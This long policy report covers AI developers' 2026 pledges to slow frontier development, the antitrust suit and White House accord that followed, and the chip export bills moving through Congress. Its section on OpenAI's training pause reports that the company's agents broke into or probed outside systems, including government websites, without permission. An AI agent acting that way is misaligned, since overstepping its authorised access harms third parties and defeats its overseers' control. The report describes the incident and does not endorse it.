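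Altman replied the same day that he agreed and would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, whose AI company was now called SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar commitments. As of 12 September, two companies had promised to give evaluators access, but no company had promised to slow its training.

### The antitrust suit

A week later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They accused the companies of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

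Antitrust law generally leaves a company free to slow down on its own, but it restricts agreements between competitors to produce less. Such an agreement can hurt customers even if prices stay the same, because the product improves more slowly. The companies would also save money, since each could spend less on research without falling behind the others.

The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and a public essay followed by public replies is thin evidence of one. Altman had made the same promise about evaluators, which does not limit anybody's output, and Google and SpaceXAI had not promised even that. But the plaintiffs did identify a real problem with Amodei's second step, because developers who agreed on how fast to improve their models would be doing roughly what the suit alleged. Amodei had written in the essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging".

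### OpenAI stops a training run, and the Senate stops two bills

OpenAI went further on 25 September, when it paused training of its most capable models. Its agents had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including American and Australian government websites. Three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

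This was the first time a leading developer had publicly stopped its largest training work over safety, as the signatories of the pause letter had wanted every developer to do. The halt was too short to take OpenAI out of the competition. In mid-November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second, behind Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2.

Meanwhile, some senators tried to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Republican senators blocked them. Fast-tracking a bill in the Senate usually requires unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so the failure is weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone. Trump had also rejected calls for more regulation on 14 September, arguing that existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI, and on 19 September he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Florida, though a Republican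 state, sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump responded with a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Altman was speaking at an OpenAI conference that day. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended the meeting, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

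The companies promised four layers of control over their frontier models:

- internal controls on the models;
- a dedicated team to oversee those controls;
- independent auditors from outside the company;
- an independent committee to review what the auditors find.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The president called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, but not a fine. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the terms into regulation.

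The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president. Both could sign because the text let each company decide whether to slow down. Nvidia gave up very little, since the controls apply to frontier models and it makes most of its money from processors. The accord had no provision for chip makers to check who was buying their chips or to build safeguards into them.

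### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lotz (2026) reported it the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei again rejected a full stop, writing that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thought developers could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

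This time he outlined a law that would require developers to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a model's release, or even its internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined procedure.

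The newest idea was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. This would give people time to study each generation before it helped to build the next. The last part of the proposal was a broader power to hold back models that reach certain levels of capability before safety and security have caught up.

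Anthropic had also taken some steps alone. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would hold back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

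### What six weeks achieves

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of these measures with a model of how AI speeds up its own development. It found that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research, so its staff could spend the six weeks finding better methods for that run and later ones. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated how long dangerous capabilities would be postponed.

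Waiting periods do better in these forecasts, because the delay recurs with each new generation of models:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland generously assumed that the longer waiting period would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. The group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown, so it has a reason to find smaller steps inadequate. But it praised the waiting period and gave Anthropic's 14 days more credit than the delay that made the headlines.

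When Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", he was comparing it with a developer's lead over its rivals. He wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind and keeps going, a company that delays for six weeks loses nearly half of its lead. A delay can therefore cause a company to lose much of its advantage and still do almost nothing to slow the arrival of dangerous AI.

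In September Amodei hoped to gain a year or two by slowing down, but in November he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies slowed down alone for as long as he wanted, they would probably lose the lead he considered essential. Lifland similarly objected that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down and therefore an agreement with China, which Amodei said little about in the second essay.

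### What the chip makers said

Amodei and Jensen Huang, then still Nvidia's chief executive, both spoke at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, on 15 September. *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Huang's answer to Amodei from the same stage. Huang called safety the top priority but considered it an engineering problem that required no new laws, and he saw no need to choose between safety and speed. He said a company that could not confirm a product was safe could simply not release it.

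Keeping a product off the market works if the product is harmless until someone sells it. The incidents with AI models that worried Amodei happened during testing, before release, so this would not have prevented them.

A few days later Huang told CBS there was a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030. Dina (2026) noted in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that he had recently taken a softer line, saying companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible, since a company can lose control of its software without ending the world, but nobody has evidence to justify a figure of exactly zero.

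Huang also questioned the developers' motives, saying in the interview that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026). He thought they really wanted "to be relieved of the laws we do have", rather than to have more laws. If he meant antitrust law, he had a point, because Amodei did want the government's help with coordination that might otherwise be illegal. But Amodei had also asked governments to require embedded evaluators, and by November he was proposing a whole statute.

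The argument continued in private at the White House, where Huang pressed Amodei about his warnings, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). Huang also led the push to rename AI "super intelligence", and on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence now have to explain that they use the word differently from the government.

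AMD's Lisa Su, who in 2023 had called slowing down the wrong answer, avoided the subject in an interview on 5 November, just after AMD's share price had fallen 17% in a day. She said she did not expect demand for AI chips to slow any time soon, and argued that more compute makes a company smarter (Ehsan, 2026, *AMD's Lisa Su Says the Market Is Being "Short-Sighted" About AI*).

### What a slowdown would do to chip orders

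The shares fell because of the midterm elections, not the developers' pledges. Democrats had won Congress two days earlier, and investors feared that new Democratic governors would pause data-centre construction (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). An index of semiconductor companies fell about 12%. Nvidia fell about 9%, its biggest one-day fall since March 2025 (정, 2026, *美 민주당 승리에 AI 규제 우려 확산⋯나스닥 5.5% 급락*).

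Investors had good reason to fear a construction freeze more than a training delay. Suppose a developer has 500,000 processors and has set aside 100,000 of them for its next pretraining run. If it postpones the run by six weeks, it frees

(100,000 × 6) ÷ (500,000 × 52) = 2.3%

of its computing for the year. It can use those chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, and it will still need them in January, so it has no reason to cancel an order. If a state stops the company from opening a data centre, on the other hand, the company has nowhere to put the new chips.

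Even a small delay matters to a chip maker that has promised rapid growth. AMD told investors to expect revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027. At 80% growth, revenue of 100 in 2026 would rise to 180 in 2027. If customers postponed a tenth of their 2027 purchases, revenue would be 162 and growth would be 62%. AMD's inventory had also risen 35%, a sensible increase given the expected orders but a costly one if they arrive late. But Su said that demand exceeded supply, so other customers might take some of the postponed chips.

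The design of a slowdown matters as much as its length. A waiting period restricts how a developer uses a new model in research, but not how many chips it buys. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research and development, which would remove one reason to buy chips, though developers could still buy them to run existing models. Amodei said at Dreamforce that current uses captured only 5% to 10% of AI's potential value, according to 정 (2026), *“AI 속도 조절” vs “기술로 해결”⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*. If he was right, inference could keep chip makers busy for years while training slowed. Most of these plans would slow Nvidia's growth but not seriously threaten its business.

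### Were the developers protecting themselves?

Huang did not say what the ulterior reasons were, but several are possible. The table lists each company's stated view and what it had publicly committed to or given up.

| Company | View of slowing down | Commitments and sacrifices, September to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For slowing, against a full pause | Outside evaluators, a six-week pretraining delay, a trial 14-day wait, limits on new releases |
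| OpenAI | Agreed with Anthropic | Promised evaluators, paused its largest training, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis endorsed the first essay | The accord, signed by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Musk endorsed the first essay | The accord |
| Nvidia | Against slowing | The accord |
| AMD | Su expected demand to keep growing | None |

**Protecting a lead.** A coordinated slowdown would suit whoever is ahead, because rivals could not overtake. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and by November Anthropic had the highest-ranked public model. This explanation fits his proposal well but fits the six-week delay poorly, because Anthropic delayed alone and its competitors could use the time to catch up. The delay was less damaging to Anthropic because it had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November,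 three weeks before announcing the delay, and could sell that in the meantime.

Musk and Hassabis had less to lose by endorsing the essay. A company that is behind gains if the leading companies slow down and it doesn't, as Musk's company would have in 2023.

**Saving compute.** A developer that is short of chips might describe a delay it needs anyway as caution. At $2 an hour each, the 100,000 idle chips in the example above would be worth about $200 million over six weeks, which a company with customers waiting could earn by serving them. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether this influenced the decision. But the company still has to pay for the training run in January, and it gets the model six weeks later. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which a chip shortage would not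 explain.

**Limiting liability** is a more convincing explanation for OpenAI's pause than for Anthropic's delay. OpenAI paused training just after its agents broke into government websites, when carrying on as before would have looked terrible in court. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. His essays may also increase Anthropic's legal risk. He described in detail how a group of AI agents could cause enormous damage, and if one of Anthropic's models ever did so, the victims' lawyers could quote him to show that the company knew of the danger. The first essay also helped bring on the antitrust suit.

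A stock-market listing gives a company a separate motive to publish warnings. Basu reported that in its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't told. This explains the warning in the prospectus, but disclosing a risk doesn't require a company to postpone a training run.

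Companies often promise to regulate themselves in the hope that legislators will leave them alone. The accord fits this pattern, since the White House favoured self-policing over new rules and six companies accepted a page of promises without penalties. Amodei's second essay does not fit, because he asked Congress for mandatory tests and a power to block models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, and complained that they acted too late.

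He may instead have wanted to shape a law that he thought was coming. Anthropic already assessed its models' risks and had let evaluators in, so a law requiring both would burden it less than its less prepared rivals. The waiting period, by contrast, would most hurt the company whose newest model is best at AI research, which in late 2026 could well have been Anthropic. That makes it the least self-serving item on his list, though Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone.

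Amodei said that caution also helps Anthropic hire, and that customers sometimes respond to it in a similar way. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He presented this as a way to improve the industry, and it also benefits Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who shares his fears, complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserted AI would turn out well if everyone did their job, without really arguing for it.

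OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. It paused training and gave up a release, and Altman said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it had another way to raise money. It had embarrassing reasons to stop, and it was selling a new flagship model within eight weeks. Still, withholding a finished model was a sacrifice whatever the motive, and two years earlier OpenAI had opposed a California bill that would have required much less.

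### What the opponents of slowing had to gain

Nvidia's interest was simpler, because a slowdown threatened both its chip sales and its investments in developers. Huang's view had hardly changed since 2023, but neither had his interests, so his consistency does not show whether he would have held the same view if it had gone against those interests. His remark that a company should pause if it felt out of control went slightly against Nvidia's interest, but it would have done Nvidia very little harm in practice because he left the decision to the developer.

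The same test is hard to apply to opponents of a slowdown, because they wanted the industry to carry on and did not have to give anything up. Trump had political reasons. He treated American dominance in AI as part of his legacy, according to Basu, and blamed Democrats for the public's growing fear of data centres. The four subscribers wanted better products for their money and would share in any damages.

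Some of their arguments hold up regardless of motive. Trump's worry about losing to China was also Amodei's reason for rejecting a full pause, and the antitrust objection would be serious no matter who funded the lawsuit. The two sides differed most over how to keep the American lead. Huang wanted to move faster, while Amodei wanted to slow down at home while "holding the line on export controls". An American slowdown can last only as long as the lead does, and chip limits might extend that lead. Anthropic's case for slowing down therefore gave it another reason to support the controls that Nvidia was fighting in Congress.

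## 2026: the chip export bills in the annual defence act

President Trump signed a defence act that left out the GAIN AI Act on 18 December 2025. On the same day Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced another bill to limit chip sales to China. A year later congressional leaders had agreed to put Mast's bill into the next defence act, along with a bill on tracking chips after export and another on the machines that make chips.

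### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) ten days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The bill would require the Commerce Department to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a sale of advanced AI chips to China or five other countries. Congress could then block the sale by joint resolution.

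The procedure comes from a 1976 law on arms sales, as Khawam explains. The president can veto the resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to stop a sale he wants. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that law, and none has stopped a sale. Advance notice still gives committee staff time to ask who the buyer is, and a president may prefer not to defend an unpopular sale in public.

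In January Mast's committee added an outright ban on the best chips. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced on 30 April, includes both a licensing rule and a ban. "Covered" chips, defined by the thresholds the senators had used in GAIN, need a licence and 30 days' notice to Congress. Officials must refuse every licence for "restricted" chips, which have a total processing performance of at least 21,000, or of at least 1,600 with a performance density of 21 or more. The H200 is just below the density limit, at about 19.4.

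Nvidia had designed chips to fit under earlier limits, so the senators set lower limits for new products. A chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 counts as restricted if it meets the Commerce Department's processing thresholds of October 2023. This test ignores memory speed, as the 2023 rules did, so a new chip built like the H20 would escape the ban. Khawam's conclusion that companies could no longer design around the rules is therefore not quite right.

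| Chip | Total processing performance | Treatment under the April text |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Licence and notice, because of its fast memory |
| H200 | 15,824 | Licence and notice |
| B200, from the Blackwell line | About 36,000 | Officials must refuse |
| New chip, first sold after 1 January 2026 | 5,000 | Officials must refuse |
| New chip built like the H20 | 2,368 | Licence and notice |

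Before approving the sale of a covered chip, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the buyer does not help the Chinese military or intelligence services, and that the sale will not leave Americans short of chips or shrink the American lead in computing power. GAIN would have required the seller to certify that it had no backlog. Certification by officials suits Nvidia better, because one late order would no longer block a sale and an administration that wants exports can sign the certificates.

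The April text would also have cancelled every existing licence for China and frozen new ones until two weeks after the department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The administration could have ended the freeze by finishing the strategy. But officials could not have changed the thresholds for a further 24 months, so the ban on restricted chips would in practice have lasted two years.

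By July the ban had shrunk to 18 months. Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) presented the ban as an extension of Trump's policy of keeping the most advanced chips from China. His summary lists the ban, the certificates and the strategy, but not the cancellation of existing licences. If Trump signs the act in December 2026 and the ban starts then, it will end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office.

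### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act deals with chips that reach China through buyers in other countries. Exporters would have to check where their advanced chips are and report any that are diverted or tampered with. Newsroom America lists three possible ways to check: inspecting the data centre, having the company attest to the location, or sending the chip a signal, known as a ping, that it must answer.

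Attestation costs least and proves least, because a dishonest reseller can attest to anything. Pings are harder to fake. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away (300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2), too close to be in mainland China. A slow response proves much less, since a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. A chip that never responds may be in a smuggler's warehouse or behind an ordinary company's firewall, so someone has to check in person.

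The Semiconductor Industry Association had called such tracking "potentially infeasible" in March, while a sponsor of the bill said Nvidia had told him privately that it could be done. On 30 November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they were outside the United States. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software can track processors for American government audits. By requiring customers to use it, Nvidia largely settled the question of whether tracking was feasible, though the software still depends on honest customers and working connections.

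Industry groups' argument about trust is stronger. In *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, written for the technology trade association ITI, Flynn argued that the bill would make foreign buyers doubt American technology and push them towards other suppliers. He wanted Congress to give the Bureau of Industry and Security more staff and money instead. Foreign suspicion is real: in 2025, when the bill was only a proposal, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over a suspected backdoor in the H20. But the bill is meant to keep chips from China, and buyers in a country like Poland may be less worried.

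Buyers would fear remote shut-off more than tracking. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could use them too. None of the three mechanisms in the Chip Security Act would switch a chip off. Opponents' real concern is what the US government might require next, once every exported chip reports to someone. That concern is fair, but nobody has proposed a bill with such further requirements.

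NBC News reported in June that six firms that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology had written to congressional leaders in support of chip tracking. They argued that verification would make American chip companies more competitive. The firms would also profit from tracking, presumably by selling verification services.

### The MATCH Act

Limits on chip sales achieve less if China can buy the machines to make its own. The Netherlands has not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, but the company sells older ones there, called deep ultraviolet machines, that can print parts of AI chips. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the MATCH Act with senators from both parties to block these sales.

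The bill would require American officials to negotiate with allied countries that make such equipment, so that they all restrict the same sales. If an ally did not agree, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's companies (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). The United States claims this power mainly because many foreign machines contain American parts or technology. Allies would have 150 days to bring their rules into line, according to Faisal.

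The Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf. But American equipment makers already had to follow American rules, so they had reason to want Dutch and Japanese rivals to follow them too, even if they disliked the rules.

Equipment makers won one concession late in 2026. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped ASML's engineers from servicing restricted machines in China. These machines need regular maintenance, so the ban would have slowly disabled equipment that Chinese factories already owned. The newer version lets companies service the machines with American permission.

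MATCH threatens more current income than the other bills. ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Nvidia's chip sales to China in the quarter to October were $2.4 billion, about 2% of its total.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A Chinese developer can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing them. Ordinary export controls don't cover this, because they apply when a chip changes country or owner, and the rented chips stay in Malaysia with the company that bought them.

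The Commerce Department tried to close the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية reported in *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, and described the rule as a first step.

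The rule places the burden on cloud providers. One with few Chinese customers may hardly notice, but a company in South-East Asia that built a data centre mainly for Chinese developers might not get its next chips. Nvidia would then lose those sales unless it found another buyer. The rule could also slow Chinese developers. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas access entirely.

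The AI OVERWATCH Act also came to include language on remote access, which Senator Dave McCormick backed. The Commerce Department was able to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule on its own, but only Congress could repeal the act if it became law.

### From the House committee to the Senate text

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January. In the days before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill on social media within 48 hours of each other. Khawam notes that their posts shared phrases and a typing error, and that several called Mast's bill a Democratic one. Mast accused Huang of paying for the posts. Nobody has shown that anyone paid for them, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. Huang and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, both opposed the bill publicly, and Sacks endorsed a post calling it an attack on presidential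 authority.

On 10 February Dario Amodei met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and then Warren, its senior Democrat. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported that Warren afterwards announced a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act with Banks and said she would join Cotton's tracking bill. She called the Senate version a reworking of GAIN. Mike Rounds, a Republican who also heard Amodei, said only that Amodei and Huang disagreed about sales to China but both wanted America to lead.

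The House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March and the MATCH Act by 36 to 8 in April, according to American Compass. On 14 July it emerged that all three chip export bills would be in the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence act, a package of changes agreed by senior senators. Beijing objected that week, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The defence act then stalled because Democrats opposed its cost and the war with Iran, and the Senate postponed it until after the elections.

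The delay gave both sides time to lobby. In August, conservative groups wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to ask for all three bills. On 3 September, ITI and other industry groups asked the armed services committees to remove the bills. The industry groups wrote that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology was harmful, and ITI called the 18-month ban "an eternity".

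Anthropic was a member of ITI but supported all three bills, so it resigned, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 September. In 2025 Anthropic had stayed in TechNet even though that association opposed the California law Anthropic had endorsed. This time it gave up its membership in a well-connected trade group, which is a small sacrifice but a larger one than signing a letter.

| Party | What it asked for in 2026 |
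|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rejection of the AI OVERWATCH Act; in September, removal or softening of the chip provisions |
| AMD | The same in September |
| OpenAI, Google | Removal of all three bills, through ITI |
| Dutch government, for ASML | No MATCH Act |
| Anthropic | Passage of all three |
| Shipment-tracking companies | Passage of the Chip Security Act |

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, provides the evidence for the two companies' lobbying in September, and its account fits what both stood to lose. The entry for OpenAI and Google relies on ITI's statement that its members were "aligned", but neither company had to argue the case under its own name, and some members probably cared about only one of the bills. The positions of Amazon and Microsoft are harder to determine. They had supported GAIN in 2025 because it exempted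 large American cloud providers, and the April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act included a similar exemption.

The White House's position was unclear. Axios reported that its officials had given technical assistance before the bills went into the Senate package, but agencies routinely advise on the wording of bills they dislike. Semafor was still reporting White House opposition in August. When Democrats used Xi Jinping's visit in September to demand votes on the bills, a spokesman defended existing policy, saying Trump already had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", but took no side on the legislation.

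### Megaspeed and the change at Nvidia

Supporters of the bills relied heavily on smuggling cases. In June FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) cited press reports of an alleged scheme to smuggle $160 million of Nvidia processors to China, and of an American investigation into Nvidia's biggest chip buyer in South-East Asia. At the price Anthropic had used in 2025, $160 million would buy fewer than 7,000 H100s, compared with the nearly 900,000 H200s that Trump's January rule would have allowed. The buyer under investigation mattered more, because a company in a third country that buys chips legally in large quantities could hide much larger diversions.

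That buyer was Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. Investigators were looking into whether it had broken American export rules. Chinese companies allegedly ended up with chips it had bought, or with access to them. No court has found that this happened.

In early November 2026, news broke that Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom reports described as a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and campaigners immediately told Reuters that the chip bills were now more likely to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Huang resigned a few days later but returned as chief executive after 11 days, with Trump's help.

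While he was away, his finance chief, Colette Kress, led the company and presented its quarterly results. She announced that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China under licence. Those sales had made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, Roll Call reported. Nvidia told investors to expect no further revenue from China.

### The hearing of 3 December

Huang gave a closed interview to two House committees on 1 December and testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. The committee's chairman, South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, opened by saying that national security "is still being jeopardized", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). He raised reports that Chinese developers were renting advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Warren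 said the main questions were how Huang had increased profits at the country's expense and why the government had let him. She accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify selling chips to China.

Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. His company had dismissed Anthropic's smuggling stories as "tall tales" nineteen months earlier. He added in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), that no company could stop smuggling alone and that government and industry had to work together.

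In his defence, Nvidia's chief executive wrote that he believed the company had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planning to, and that he had not thought at the time that Megaspeed was doing so. Both statements are about beliefs, so they could be true even if Megaspeed's chips did go to China. Investigators will want to know what checks Nvidia made and what its staff reported. The chief executive also said he had never given the former Megaspeed executive confidential information and had not thought she was a spy.

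Nvidia has since created the jobs of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. These changes are sensible, though they came after a year of public reports about Megaspeed.

Huang testified that America should have the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Banks pointed out that GAIN had tried to guarantee something close to this, and that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it. Huang replied that he did not know the bill's details and did not remember calling it harmful to the United States, though he had told reporters a year earlier that it was. He did not argue that GAIN's backlog test might have stopped sales that no American wanted to prevent, which would have been a reasonable ground for supporting the principle but opposing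 the bill.

Scott also ordered Nvidia to preserve its records on alleged diversions, internal export reviews and dealings with the Justice Department, as Williams and Cirrone (2026) reported in *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation*.

### Where the bills stood in early December

Shortly before the hearing began, Scott agreed to put all three bills in the final defence act. It was the first time he had signalled his support, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He had not done so after Amodei met his committee's Republicans in February or when the bills entered the Senate text in July.

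He was the last person whose agreement the sponsors needed. People involved in the talks told the press that House and Senate leaders had already accepted the bills with only small changes and expected to publish the full text within days. The table below gives the terms they described.

| Bill | Terms reported on 4 December | Main change during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips; limits on remote access | Ban cut from two years |
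| Chip Security Act | Commerce Department must require location tracking or inventory monitoring | Companies may have an alternative to tracking |
| MATCH Act | 150 days for allies to align their rules before American controls apply | Servicing with permission instead of a ban |

Both chambers still had to pass the act, and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century. In *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026), Darrell West of Brookings said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted more defence spending and money for the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser, whose group campaigns for AI safeguards, gave at least two of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips.

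Trump had said several times that China should not have Blackwell chips or their successor, Vera Rubin, so he had little reason to veto the ban. It was less clear whether he would accept the rest, and the White House often asks for changes at this stage. Voters were unlikely to object to the limits. In a Reagan Institute survey published on the day of the hearing, 57% wanted strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% did not, IANS reported in *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

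### Why these bills got further than GAIN

GAIN had also been in the Senate's defence act, and negotiators removed it in December 2025 at almost the same point in the calendar.

| | Defence act of December 2025 | Defence act pending in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export bills | GAIN | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security, MATCH |
| Action in the House beforehand | None; its defence act left GAIN out | Committee votes of 42–2, 42–0 and 36–8 |
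| Developers and cloud providers in favour | Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon | Anthropic |
| White House | Called lawmakers to have GAIN removed | Helped with wording, reportedly opposed the bills in August |
| Result by early December | Negotiators dropped it | Leaders agreed to include all three |

Lobbying by developers is the weakest explanation for the difference. Anthropic worked harder in 2026, but it had lost its two largest allies from 2025, and ITI claimed that OpenAI and Google were on the other side. If corporate support had been decisive, GAIN should have had the better chance.

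Evidence of smuggling helped the Chip Security Act much more than the other bills. It probably explains the unanimous vote on that act, since nobody in Congress wants to defend smugglers. It does not support the case for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which mostly restricts sales the government could otherwise approve. Support for that bill more likely came from Trump's decision to allow H200 exports, which he announced five days after the press reported that GAIN was dead. Members who had trusted the administration to refuse such sales now had to pass a law if they wanted to prevent them. The House committee voted on the AI OVERWATCH Act six weeks after Trump's announcement.

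The bills had been in the Senate text since July, before the scandal, but the scandal may well explain why they stayed. GAIN failed in 2025 in the private talks between the two chambers, where a company needs a few powerful allies more than a majority, and Nvidia had them. When the talks reached the same point in 2026, Nvidia's chief executive was on national television answering questions about a suspected spy, and Scott endorsed the bills that morning.

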